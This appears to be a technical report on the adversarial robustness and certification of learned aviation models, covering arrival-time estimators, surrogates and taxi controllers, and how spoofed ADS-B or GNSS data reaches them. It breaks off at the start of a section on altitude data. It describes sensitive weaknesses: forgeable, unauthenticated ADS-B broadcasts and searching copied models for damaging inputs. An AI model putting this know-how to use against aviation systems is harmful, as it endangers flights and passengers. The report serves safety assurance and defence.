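# Adversarial Robustness and Safety Assurance of Learned Arrival-Time Estimators and Flight-Control Functions in Aviation

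## What adversarial robustness means for a model that outputs a number

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model performs when someone changes its inputs slightly in the most damaging way. The best-known examples come from image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mistake one object for another. The models at issue in aviation are often regressors, which output a number such as minutes to landing, metres of runway needed to stop, or degrees of steering, rather than classifiers, which pick a category. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an aerospace paper, names local instability, a large swing in the output after a small change in the input, as a major failure mode of learned models. Whether a regressor is judged unstable depends largely on how big a swing counts as large.

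### Learned regressors in aviation

Developers build these regressors by supervised training on past cases with known answers, such as the positions and speeds of thousands of arriving aircraft and the times they landed. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are close to the recorded answers on average. This does not limit the error on any single input, so a model that is accurate on average can still be fragile.

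*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, covers only offline learning, in which training ends before the software is installed on the aircraft and the weights then stay frozen. Engineers can therefore examine the exact function that will run before it enters service, and so can an attacker who obtains a copy.

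Neural networks and boosted trees are both common in this field. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each layer, and its output normally changes continuously as the inputs change. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the input by threshold tests, such as whether the distance is above 100 nautical miles, and contributes a fixed number, so the total stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps.

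Arrival-time estimators include both boosted trees and neural networks. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) describes a boosted-tree regressor for arrivals, developed with a major international airport, and *Efficient Real-Time Aircraft ETA Prediction via Feature Tokenization Transformer* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. This report also covers flight control and related functions. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, examined a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along a taxi route. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, studied networks that would replace the numeric table behind the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, because the table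 is large enough to strain the storage of certified avionics. Some of the most detailed evidence on regressors comes from a related group, surrogate models, which are trained to approximate slow physical calculations such as structural stress or braking distance.

### Small changes chosen to do harm

Suppose an aircraft is 120 nautical miles (NM) from the runway and flying at a steady 400 knots (nautical miles per hour). Dividing distance by speed gives an arrival time of 0.3 hours, or 18.0 minutes, from now. Real arrivals slow down and turn, but this simple formula is easy to check.

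Suppose the reported distance can be wrong by up to 1 NM and the reported speed by up to 10 knots. The perturbation set is all the input changes within those limits, and an adversarial perturbation is a member of the set chosen to make the output as wrong as possible. For the formula, it changes the inputs to 121 NM and 390 knots. Both errors push the estimate later, to 18.6 minutes, which is 37 seconds late. At 121 NM and 410 knots the errors partly cancel, and the estimate is about 18 seconds early. Random errors often cancel in this way, but an adversary picks the combination in which they don't. That combination can be found by hand for a formula with two inputs, but finding it for a learned model with hundreds of inputs requires a search algorithm.

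Vidot and colleagues trace perturbations to natural causes such as sensor noise, to failures such as invalid data from a degraded sensor, and to malice. A worst-case limit over the perturbation set covers all three, so it has some value even to an operator who doubts that anyone would attack an arrival estimate. Testing with random noise does not establish such a limit, because a model that copes with thousands of samples may still perform badly at a point that none of them hit.

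Most research on adversarial robustness concerns classifiers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models whose inputs are columns of numbers and categories, found that 58 of 61 attacks targeted classification.

### Failure relative to a tolerance

When a classifier fails, its label visibly changes, but a regressor's output may change by half a second or by five, and nothing inside the model defines how large a change counts as failure. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, observe that defences for classifiers are designed to prevent any change under small perturbations, while a regressor's output has to change with its input. The limit must be set outside the model as a tolerance, which is the largest output error that the surrounding system can accept.

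With a tolerance in hand, the usual definition is short. A model f is locally stable at an input x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

Here x′ is an altered input, ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the alteration, δ limits that size and so fixes the perturbation set, and ε is the tolerance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives almost the same formula for "stability of the model" in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not yet regulation. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) had already defined robustness for regressors, with the roles of δ and ε swapped, so *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) overstates the gap when it says that no formal definitions of adversarial attacks exist for regression. The field has not agreed on one definition or on how to choose δ and ε.

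Whether an estimator counts as stable depends on the perturbation size and tolerance chosen. Suppose the 1 NM and 10 knot perturbation shifts a learned estimator's output by 95 seconds, a figure invented for illustration. The same estimator is stable at a tolerance of two minutes but unstable at one minute.

Airbus has published a robustness study of regression models for aircraft, though not for arrival times. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested research prototypes that predict 81 stress values in an aircraft structure from 216 load values. They let every load vary by up to 5% of its own value. Each output could then vary by 5% of the predicted stress, or by plus or minus 1 where the normalized prediction was 10 or less, because 5% of a value near zero would be too tight a limit. Structural experts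 supplied these thresholds. One network failed at 442 of 1,000 test points, and another, trained for far longer, failed at 448. A point counted as a failure if any one of its 81 outputs could leave its band, so these figures do not mean that 44% of individual stress predictions were unstable.

Such a result is also limited because it is local. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that they checked a finite number of points and proved nothing about the continuous range between them. A local result is further limited for a controller, because each output changes the next input. Julian and colleagues point out that robustness on individual images does not address behavior over many steps, when a tolerable steering error may repeat until the aircraft leaves its path.

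### The Lipschitz constant

One number can summarize how steep a function is. The Lipschitz constant K of a function f is the smallest number for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs. If K multiplied by δ is no greater than ε, the model is locally stable everywhere. Turned round, an engineer who knows K and ε can tolerate input errors up to ε/K. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: a model may fail it because of one steep region and still be stable at the point of interest.

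In the arrival formula, at 120 NM and 400 knots, an extra mile adds 9 seconds and a lost knot adds about 2.7 seconds. At 150 knots and the same distance, a lost knot adds about 19 seconds, seven times as much. A constant large enough for the slow aircraft would therefore allow a learned model to react seven times too strongly to a lost knot on the fast one. Nguyen and Raff make this objection in general terms and prefer a local constant, K(x), which varies with the input x. They note that this constant must be estimated everywhere, which is hardest in the sparse tail of the data.

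Boosted trees have no finite K because their output jumps at thresholds, so an arbitrarily small step across one can change the output by a fixed amount. The definition with δ and ε still applies, since it limits the size of a jump without assuming a slope.

### Inputs in different units

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ combines changes in all the inputs into one size, which makes no sense when one input is in nautical miles and another in knots. A limit of 10 raw units would allow a distance error of 10 NM, equivalent to 90 seconds in the example, alongside a speed error of 10 knots, equivalent to about 28 seconds. Recording the distance in metres would change the perturbation set, because the same limit would then allow a distance error of only 10 metres, equivalent to a twentieth of a second. Taxiing models have the same problem. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control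 Systems* (2024), for example, describes the aircraft by its sideways position, within 11 metres of the centreline, and its heading error, within 30 degrees.

Scaling removes the problem but requires choosing a scale for each input. Nguyen and Raff normalized each input with statistics from the training data and then let every input move by up to 0.1. This is convenient for comparing methods across unrelated data sets but less suitable for an aircraft, because the spread of distances in a training set doesn't show how wrong a position report can be. The 5% rule at Airbus avoids that fault, but the error it permits shrinks with the size of the input. This is harmless for large loads but awkward for some other inputs. For example, an aircraft exactly on the taxiway centreline has a sideways position of zero, so the rule permits no error in it.

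A more defensible approach is to divide each input by the largest error its source could plausibly produce. In the running example, the units become 1 NM and 10 knots, and the perturbation set contains every input in which neither value changes by more than one unit.

### Errors in one direction

Errors in one direction are often worse than errors in the other, but the definition above treats them as equally bad. If a model overestimates braking distance, some runway is wasted, but if it underestimates the distance, the aircraft may run off the end. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) defines a safe surrogate as one that overestimates the reference braking distance with high probability.

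Making a network safe against errors in one direction makes it less accurate overall. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022), presented for Airbus, reports that an ordinary network had a mean squared error of 5.3 and under-estimated the distance in about 55% of test cases. A second network, trained to prevent under-estimates and with its estimates shifted upward, had an estimated under-estimation rate of 1 in 100,000 or less, but its mean squared error was 94. An engineer would still want the second network on the runway, because under-estimating braking distance is the unsafe error.

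Local stability, as *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) defines it, can have separate lower and upper limits instead of a single ε. For example, an arrival planner might accept an estimate 90 seconds too late but only 30 seconds too early. A single tolerance would be too strict in one direction or too lax in the other.

### False data and real change

Local stability compares a model's output on one input with its output on nearby inputs. It does not measure whether the output should have changed, which matters just as much for a regressor.

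If the data for the aircraft at 120 NM and 400 knots falsely read 121 NM and 390 knots, the exact formula returns 18.6 minutes, which is wrong by about 37 seconds. This is the unavoidable error, which even a perfect model would make on false inputs. The illustrative learned model, correct on the true data, shifts by 95 seconds on the false data. The remaining 58 seconds or so are added error, which comes from the learned model itself. Better training can reduce the added error, but addressing the unavoidable error requires better data or an independent check on the data. No model that calculates correctly from these false inputs could meet a tolerance of 30 seconds.

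If the aircraft really is at 121 NM and 390 knots, the inputs are identical, but the right answer is 18.6 minutes, so the output should change.

| Output for 121 NM and 390 knots | Error if the data are false (truth: 18 min 0 s) | Error if the data are true (truth: 18 min 37 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact formula: 18 min 37 s | 37 s | 0 s |
| Illustrative learned model: 19 min 35 s | 95 s | 58 s |
| Model that does not move: 18 min 0 s | 0 s | 37 s |

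No function of distance and speed alone can score zero in both columns. The model in the last row would pass any test of local stability at this point, but it would be wrong about every aircraft that had actually slowed down.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three comparisons for classifiers that also apply to models that output a number. One can compare the new output with the old output, with the right answer for the original input, or with the right answer for the altered input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adds that the third comparison is usually impossible to measure because nobody has the right answer for the altered input. Engineers can measure added error for a surrogate, such as one for braking distance, because they can run the original calculation at any input. They can only estimate it for arrival times, because no record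 exists of when a flight would have landed from a position it never occupied.

The distinction also affects how to read the Airbus stress results. The arrival formula itself fails the same test, which varies the inputs by up to 5% and allows the output to change by no more than 5%. In the worst case, 126 NM at 380 knots, the estimate moves by about 114 seconds, more than 10% of 18 minutes, even though the arithmetic is exact. The 442 unstable points may likewise include some where the physics itself is sensitive, and the property as defined does not distinguish those from faults in the network.

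Nguyen and Raff's remedy is, in principle, not to penalize a model for a change in output that the true function would also show. Because they don't have the true function, they estimate the allowable change from the difference between each training example and its nearest neighbour. In their attack tests, however, they still assume that a perturbation leaves the right answer essentially unchanged, which they concede is "not absolutely true".

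Training a model only to keep its output stable can make it ignore input changes that should alter the output. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that deep networks can be too insensitive to changes that matter, as well as too sensitive to changes that don't. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), found that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more prone to errors of insensitivity than classifiers without that training. Both results concern classifiers, but the last row of the table shows the same insensitivity in a regressor.

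*Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation* (Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh, 2022), a collaboration with Bombardier, describes a test of whether a model's output moves in the right direction when its inputs change. Domain experts wrote down which way an output should go when particular inputs rise or fall, and the method then searched near real data points for violations, with an allowance for sensor noise. For the arrival example, the rule would be that more distance and less speed must give a later time. The motionless model breaks this rule because its output does not change. The illustrative learned model passes even though its output changes too much, so a check on direction also needs a limit on the size of the change.

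## How learned arrival-time estimators work and what their errors cost

In air traffic management, an estimated time of arrival (ETA) is normally the predicted time of touchdown. The in-block time, when the aircraft parks and sets its brakes, is later by the length of the taxi. One flight can have several ETAs at once because different organizations compute them from different data and for different purposes.

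### Who computes arrival times

The flight management system, the onboard computer that holds the route and guides the aircraft along it, predicts when the aircraft will pass each point ahead. Airlines use ETAs to assign gates, ground crews and connections. Air traffic control units use estimates based on surveillance data to put arrivals in order. In Europe, the intergovernmental agency EUROCONTROL runs the Enhanced Tactical Flow Management System (ETFMS), which combines data from many sources into a shared ETA for each flight from the time its flight plan is filed. Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby point out in *PETA*, a 2023 EUROCONTROL conference paper, that the most accurate ETA at a given moment does not always reach everyone who could use it.

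### The conventional calculation

A conventional estimate needs a route, a speed schedule and a wind forecast. The software cuts the route into segments and takes from the schedule the speed at which the aircraft should fly each one. It converts that figure into true airspeed, the speed through the air, and then allows for the wind to get the speed over the ground. The segment times add up to the estimate:

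time to landing = Σ dᵢ / (vᵢ + wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the length of segment i, vᵢ is the true airspeed and wᵢ is the wind along the track, negative for a headwind. The aircraft 120 NM out at 400 knots takes more than 18 minutes when the calculation includes a descent and an approach. The figures below are illustrative.

| Segment | Length | True airspeed | Headwind | Ground speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
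| Cruise | 60 NM | 440 knots | 40 knots | 400 knots | 9 min 0 s |
| Descent | 40 NM | 320 knots | 20 knots | 300 knots | 8 min 0 s |
| Approach | 20 NM | 180 knots | 0 knots | 180 knots | 6 min 40 s |
| Total | 120 NM | | | | 23 min 40 s |

An engineer can calculate the effect of a bad input from the formula. An extra 20 knots of headwind adds 28 seconds on the cruise segment and 50 seconds on the approach, even though the approach is a third as long.

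The formula leaves out controllers' instructions, which may give the aircraft a shortcut, add turns or put it in a holding pattern while others land. *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (2025), a study of Singapore's Changi Airport, avoids part of this difficulty by predicting when each aircraft will cross a boundary 50 NM out, because holding and speed changes are common inside the terminal area. Learned estimators that predict landing time have to learn the usual effect of these interventions from past flights.

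### A learned estimator, step by step

*Efficient Real-Time Aircraft ETA Prediction via Feature Tokenization Transformer* describes a learned arrival-time estimator that researchers at Singapore's Institute for Infocomm Research built for Changi Airport. They used a month of ADS-B data from about 8,300 aircraft in October 2022. ADS-B data are the position and speed reports that aircraft broadcast, which an attacker can imitate. The researchers found each landing time by matching the aircraft's track to a runway. For every second that an aircraft spent between 300 and 10 NM from the airport, the correct estimate was the time left until landing.

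The estimator uses thirteen inputs for each aircraft. Latitude, longitude and ground speed come from the broadcasts, and the aircraft's direction from the airport follows from its position. The others are the runway direction, the day, the hour, the aircraft's wake turbulence category (roughly, its weight class) and five values from the airport weather report. The inputs don't include the aircraft's altitude or anything about other traffic. Two aircraft with the same thirteen values therefore get the same estimate, even if one has no traffic ahead of it and the other is queued behind ten aircraft.

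Before the continuous inputs enter the model, the software replaces each value with its rank among the training values and maps the ranks onto a bell curve, which puts quantities in different units on a common scale. The same error can therefore change the model's input by different amounts, because a 10-knot error crosses more ranks at speeds that are common in the training data than at rare ones. This is another reason to base the perturbation set on plausible errors in the source values, before the conversion.

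The model then turns each prepared number into a list of up to 256 numbers by multiplying it by learned weights and adding a learned offset. Runway direction is a category, so the model learns one list for each possible direction. Two transformer blocks then combine the lists using attention, which computes how strongly each input should affect the processing of the others. This allows the effect of approaching from the west, for example, to depend on the runway in use. The model outputs a single number, the estimated time left until landing.

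The researchers trained the model on 23 days of data, tuned it on four more, and kept another four for the final test. Training minimized the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error, whether early or late. In use, the model would produce a new estimate for every aircraft once a second. It processes a batch of 40 aircraft in about 52 microseconds, or some 770,000 estimates a second. That is far more than an airport needs, and the same speed would help anyone searching a copy of the model for damaging inputs.

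### Errors by direction and distance

The transformer's mean absolute error was 104.6, compared with 112.2 for a boosted-tree model with the same inputs. The paper gives no unit, but only seconds are consistent with the percentages it reports. As aircraft approach, errors shrink in seconds but grow relative to the time remaining. For arrivals from the west, the mean error falls from 125 seconds at 250 to 300 NM to 52 seconds at 10 to 50 NM.

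| Arriving from | Mean error at 10–50 NM | Mean percentage error at 250–300 NM | Mean percentage error at 10–50 NM | Estimates wrong by over 20% at 250–300 NM | Estimates wrong by over 20% at 10–50 NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 37 s | 4.1% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| North | 28 s | 4.1% | 8.2% | 1.2% | 10.1% |
| South | 25 s | 4.0% | 7.6% | under 0.1% | 5.6% |
| West | 52 s | 5.5% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 11.9% |

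Western arrivals are the hardest to predict. This may be because, in the flight data, the times to landing at 200 NM form two separate clusters for western arrivals that land from the north. A model that outputs one number cannot represent both clusters. In a hypothetical case where 60% of these flights take 40 minutes, 40% take 46, and the inputs do not distinguish them, the estimate with the smallest mean absolute error is 40 minutes, which is six minutes too short for 40% of the flights.

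The Singapore researchers measure robustness by the share of estimates with large percentage errors. They did not alter the inputs, so the figures show accuracy on ordinary flights but not how far an adversarial perturbation could move the output.

### Landing order that flips between updates

On sample flights, the boosted-tree estimates oscillated from one second to the next, which is unsurprising for a model whose output jumps at thresholds. Such changes can reverse the planned landing order. In the researchers' example, two aircraft have ETAs of 10:05 and 10:08, and the next update gives 10:06 and 10:04. A later update may reverse the order again.

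The transformer's estimates changed smoothly on the sample flights, which should make the landing order steadier. The evidence is a set of plotted examples, with no count of how often the order flipped under either model. Smoothness along a recorded track is also weaker than local stability, because a real aircraft's successive positions cover only a few of the possible input changes. The researchers expect that even with this model, a working system would need further processing to keep landing aircraft separated.

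### EUROCONTROL's combined models

The Singapore model covers only aircraft already in the air. EUROCONTROL's researchers wanted to improve predictions made hours before departure, when errors are much larger. Across about two million European flights in 2022, the median flight arrived six minutes later than the existing system, ETFMS, had predicted when the airline filed its flight plan. Just after take-off, the median error was zero, and half of all flights landed within four minutes of the prediction. Most of the earlier error therefore came from not knowing when the aircraft would take off.

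The 2023 paper introduced the system, called PETA for "predicted ETA", and a journal version, *Combining Machine Learning Models to Improve Estimated Time of Arrival Predictions* (Dalmau, Trzmiel and Kirby, 2025), added a live trial. PETA combines three boosted-tree models. Knock-on predicts how much a late inbound aircraft will delay its next flight. When an airport or a piece of airspace lacks capacity, flow managers assign delays that hold flights on the ground, and FADE predicts how those delays will change. AirborneTime predicts the time from take-off to landing.

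PETA works through an aircraft's flights in order. For a flight that has not left, it calculates the time available to turn the aircraft around by subtracting the previous flight's predicted arrival time from the planned departure time. Knock-on uses this figure to predict a delay. If flow managers have restricted the flight, PETA takes the larger of the Knock-on and FADE predictions. It then adds the delay, the ETFMS taxi time and the AirborneTime prediction to the planned departure time from the gate. The resulting ETA is the starting point for the aircraft's next flight.

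An invented example shows how an error travels through this chain. An aircraft should land at 10:00 and leave again at 10:30. Knock-on predicts a delay of 15 minutes and FADE predicts 25, so PETA uses the larger value, 25. With 12 minutes of taxiing and 80 minutes in the air, the ETA is 12:27. Suppose a false report moves the first landing to 10:20 and Knock-on raises its prediction by the same 20 minutes, to 35. The ETA becomes 12:37, only 10 minutes later, because the original ETA already included FADE's 25-minute delay. This 10-minute error then passes to the flight after that.

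Dalmau and colleagues trained the models on data from January 2022 to February 2023 and tested them on the following four months. One prediction in twenty has an error larger than the 95th percentile shown in the table below.

| Quantity predicted | Mean error, existing system | Mean error, learned model | 95th percentile, existing system | 95th percentile, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from a late inbound aircraft | 10.3 min | 6.6 min | 34.0 min | 18.6 min |
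| Flow-management delay | 15.2 min | 9.7 min | 56.0 min | 30.6 min |
| Airborne time | 5.0 min | 3.4 min | 13.6 min | 9.3 min |

The combined system helped most well before departure. Four to six hours ahead, it cut the mean ETA error from 30.4 to 19.9 minutes, but in the last half hour it cut the error only from 14.5 to 12.1. It was more accurate than the existing system in about two-thirds of predictions, by an average of 14 minutes. In the other third it was less accurate, by an average of 7 minutes and a median of 4. These figures imply a net gain of about 7 minutes per prediction. The gap between the average and the median implies that some losses were much larger than 7 minutes, but neither paper gives the largest.

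FADE performs poorly when a flow-management delay stays the same or grows. It accounts only for restrictions on the flight itself, but restrictions elsewhere in the network can also affect the delay. When it wrongly predicts that a delay will shrink, the ETA is too early.

AirborneTime's most important input is the flying time that ETFMS already predicts. It corrects that estimate but cannot serve as an independent check on it, because false data in ETFMS would affect both estimates.

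During an eight-month live trial, airlines, airports and air traffic control organizations could request PETA's predictions. Of the six that answered a survey, four had used the system. All four found its predictions better than their existing ones, but none had based an operational decision on them. The trial therefore provides evidence about accuracy but almost none about the consequences of errors. Both papers also state that each model's sensitivity to input errors "remains unquantified", which is the most important missing result for adversarial robustness.

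### Why average error says little about the worst case

An estimator's mean error can be small even when one of its estimates is very wrong. If 999 estimates are each wrong by one minute and one is wrong by an hour, the mean error is about 64 seconds. Reducing the one-hour error to one minute would lower the mean by less than four seconds. Training to minimize mean error therefore tends to leave an extreme error in place if removing it would make many ordinary estimates slightly worse.

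Percentiles are more informative. *Copula Entropy* (2025), a review, describes a boosted-tree model for Shanghai Pudong Airport that was within three minutes for about 70% of its predictions and within five for about 90%, but these figures don't limit the error in the remaining 10%. Some researchers now use models that predict a range of likely times, as in *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025). A range learned from ordinary flights can also be wrong when the inputs are false.

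A system that updates its estimates for 40 aircraft every second makes about 3.5 million estimates a day, so an error that affects one estimate in a million would occur about three times a day. Such errors would probably cluster on a few unusual flights, but an adversary could deliberately cause them on others.

### From a wrong estimate to delay and fuel

The effect of an error depends on its direction and on how busy the runway is. Suppose the runway accepts one landing every two minutes, and ten aircraft follow the one at 120 NM at exactly that spacing. With false data, the illustrative learned model estimates an arrival time for the first aircraft that is 95 seconds too late. The planning software delays all ten followers by 95 seconds to preserve the spacing. The first aircraft then lands on time, and the followers fly a combined total of almost 16 extra minutes. At an assumed 40 kg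 of fuel a minute, they burn about 630 kg of extra fuel. Of the 95 seconds, 37 are unavoidable error, which accounts for about 6 of the 16 minutes.

An estimate that is too early causes a different problem. If the first aircraft's estimate is 95 seconds too early, a follower that will actually arrive 30 seconds behind it seems to have a safe gap of just over two minutes. Controllers discover the conflict later, on their surveillance displays, and have to slow or turn the follower at short notice. They separate aircraft by position rather than ETA, so the error mainly adds workload and delay, as long as the displayed positions are correct.

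Errors across many flights affect the whole network. Flow managers compare the number of aircraft they expect in each period with the number that the airport or airspace can handle. If wrong ETAs put too many flights in one hour, managers may hold aircraft on the ground unnecessarily. They may also miss a real peak when the errors make its flights look more spread out than they are. According to Dalmau and colleagues, such bunching leads to holding patterns, interrupted descents and longer routes, all of which burn fuel. At the airport, a wrong ETA also disrupts gates, ground staff and passenger connections. Neither EUROCONTROL paper estimates the cost of these effects.

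### Advice on the ground and control in the air

On the ground, an ETA usually reaches a person or a planning tool before it affects an aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is expanding this kind of use. *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026) reported in November that the agency had extended its new AI-based traffic system, SMART, to the whole country. According to the FAA, SMART predicts traffic flows and potential conflicts from schedules, weather and capacity. FLYING Magazine reports that controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. A person who receives an estimate can catch an absurd one, but is much less likely to notice one that is wrong by 95 seconds. Advisory use still needs a safety argument, and EUROCONTROL has made one for a learned model of climb and descent.

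An onboard function that flies to a required time uses the arrival estimate directly. Controllers assign a time for the aircraft to cross a point, and the flight management system adjusts the speed to meet it. An aircraft 120 NM from the point, flying at 400 knots and required to arrive in 18 minutes, is already on schedule. If the estimator wrongly outputs 19 minutes 35 seconds, the function would speed the aircraft up to about 435 knots. The aircraft would arrive 87 seconds early if it held that speed all the way. Later estimates may correct the mistake, and limits on the commanded speed reduce its effect, but the error will already have changed the aircraft's motion and therefore the estimator's next inputs.

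No learned ETA function appears to be in certified airborne use as of late 2026, although the evidence is indirect. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the European agency's first AI rules were still a proposal and that developers were demonstrating cockpit systems at its conference. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) expected the first approvals to be for runway-overrun alerting, followed by traffic detection. EASA approved an overrun-alerting system for Embraer's E2 airliner in July 2026, but *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA* (AIN, 2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms", which could be conventional calculations. The small-aircraft products in *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) deal with maintenance records, pilot assistance and visual detection of hazards. The flight management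 system in *Universal Avionics Connected FMS Receives EASA Certification* (AIN, 2026) has new wireless data syncing, which transfers data but does not estimate arrival times.

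## How false or disturbed data can reach the model

A trained estimator computes its output in the same way whether a position report is true or false, so its exposure to bad data depends on where each input comes from and what can alter it on the way. The table covers six kinds of input, but not every estimator uses all six. The Singapore model, for example, uses neither altitude nor traffic. The entries on data links, databases and data feeds draw on *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026), which lists threats to electric air taxis. Many of these threats also exist in commercial aircraft.

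| Input | Usual source | Main protection | Fault or natural disturbance | Deliberate act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Satellite receiver on the aircraft, via ADS-B | Comparison with radar | Solar storms, reflected signals, faulty equipment | Jamming, false satellite signals, forged broadcasts |
| Ground speed | Same receiver and broadcast | Comparison with successive positions | As for position | As for position |
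| Altitude | Air-pressure sensor, via ADS-B | Comparison with satellite altitude | Sensor fault | Forged broadcasts |
| Wind | Forecasts, airport reports, aircraft measurements | Signed data feeds, comparison of sources | Outdated forecast, false ground speed | Compromised data feed |
| Flight plan | Airline filing and later changes | Authenticated data links | Missing update after a change of route | Forged data-link message, altered navigation database |
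| Traffic | Surveillance of all other aircraft | Radar, location by several receivers | Interference across a whole area | Broadcasts from non-existent aircraft |

### Why anyone can forge an ADS-B broadcast

An aircraft sends an ADS-B message about every half second. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (Ying, Mazer and colleagues, 2019) explains that each full-length message contains the aircraft's 24-bit address, 56 bits of data such as position or velocity, and a 24-bit parity check. The receiver recalculates the parity value to find bits that changed by accident in transmission. The calculation is public, so an attacker can give a forged message a correct parity value, and the message contains nothing that proves who sent it.

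A cryptographic signature would prove who sent a message, but it would require changing the message format or sending additional messages. Authorities would also have to distribute and protect keys for aircraft worldwide. Without signatures, someone with a transmitter on the ground can replay old messages or invent an aircraft, and a real aircraft can broadcast under another aircraft's address.

A signature would not prevent all false data, because an aircraft whose own satellite receiver computes a false position will broadcast it in a genuine message.

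### Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

GPS and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) use signals that are very weak when they reach an aircraft. Jamming overpowers these signals, so the receiver gets no position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a false position or time. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a paper from the trade body for air navigation services, also lists unintentional disturbances, including solar effects, faulty equipment and reflections from nearby objects.

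Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working, but spoofing can go unnoticed for longer. According to EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (July 2026), interference can produce misleading values for position, satellite altitude, ground speed, wind speed and time, and can corrupt ADS-B reports. The position may also be wrong after the aircraft has left the affected area, for example on approach. The International Air Transport Association's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An aircraft at 400 knots covers 200 NM in 30 minutes, so interference far from an airport can still affect its arrival estimates.

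Jamming can cause false inputs as well as missing ones. If the software keeps using the last known position for 30 seconds, the 400-knot aircraft in the running example will be 3.3 NM closer than its input indicates, and the estimate of time remaining will be 30 seconds too long.

Technical remedies are years away. In *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, a 2025 working paper, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, expects standards for authenticating the navigation messages of Europe's Galileo satellites to apply from 2029. It expects more resistant receivers, which use several frequencies and satellite systems, to enter service between 2032 and 2035. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), written jointly with EASA, assumes that interference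 will continue for the foreseeable future. It also describes work on an ADS-B message in which an aircraft would report interference with its receiver. An arrival-time system could use that report to set aside the affected inputs.

### Interference in 2025 and 2026

IATA's flight-data programme recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The rate barely rose in the last year, but it counts lost signals, so it is a poor measure of spoofing. Incident reports to IATA showed 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an Aviation Week article, reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach.

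The regional figures are much higher. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces data from six affected states on the airspace of Poland, the Baltic states, Finland and Sweden. Interference affected about 7.5% of flights there in May 2024 and 27.4% in April 2025. The number of affected flights rose from 23,438 in January 2025 to 41,282 in April. ICAO's assembly later condemned the interference by a large majority, according to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025).

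The same ICAO paper shows false positions entering surveillance data. Between November 2024 and February 2025, a transmitter near Rostov in Russia spoofed 293 flights. The aircraft were real and their own transmitters were working, but they broadcast more than 21,000 false positions that traced a circle around the city.

EASA's July 2026 bulletin reports that interference has become still more severe and sophisticated, but BB.LV's *Latvia Reports Hundreds of GPS Interferences in the Sky* (2026) reports Latvia's first slight decrease after years of growth. On 9 November, aircraft lost GPS over the southern North Sea, well west of the usual areas. HEXBIRD's analysis of flight data, *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026*, counts about 80 aircraft in 19 minutes, while Martinsen (2026), in *140 fly ramt af jamming*, gives more than 140 and notes that nobody has confirmed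 the source. A public daily interference map stayed green, so an operator who relied on it would have missed the event.

Later that month, interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio in Finland. The aircraft climbed again and landed from a different direction (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*). Events like this change the flight as well as the data about it, so removing the false position reports would not correct an arrival-time estimate that assumed the original approach.

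### Altitude, wind, flight plans and traffic

The altitude in an ordinary ADS-B position message comes from air pressure, so satellite spoofing does not change it. A forged broadcast can.
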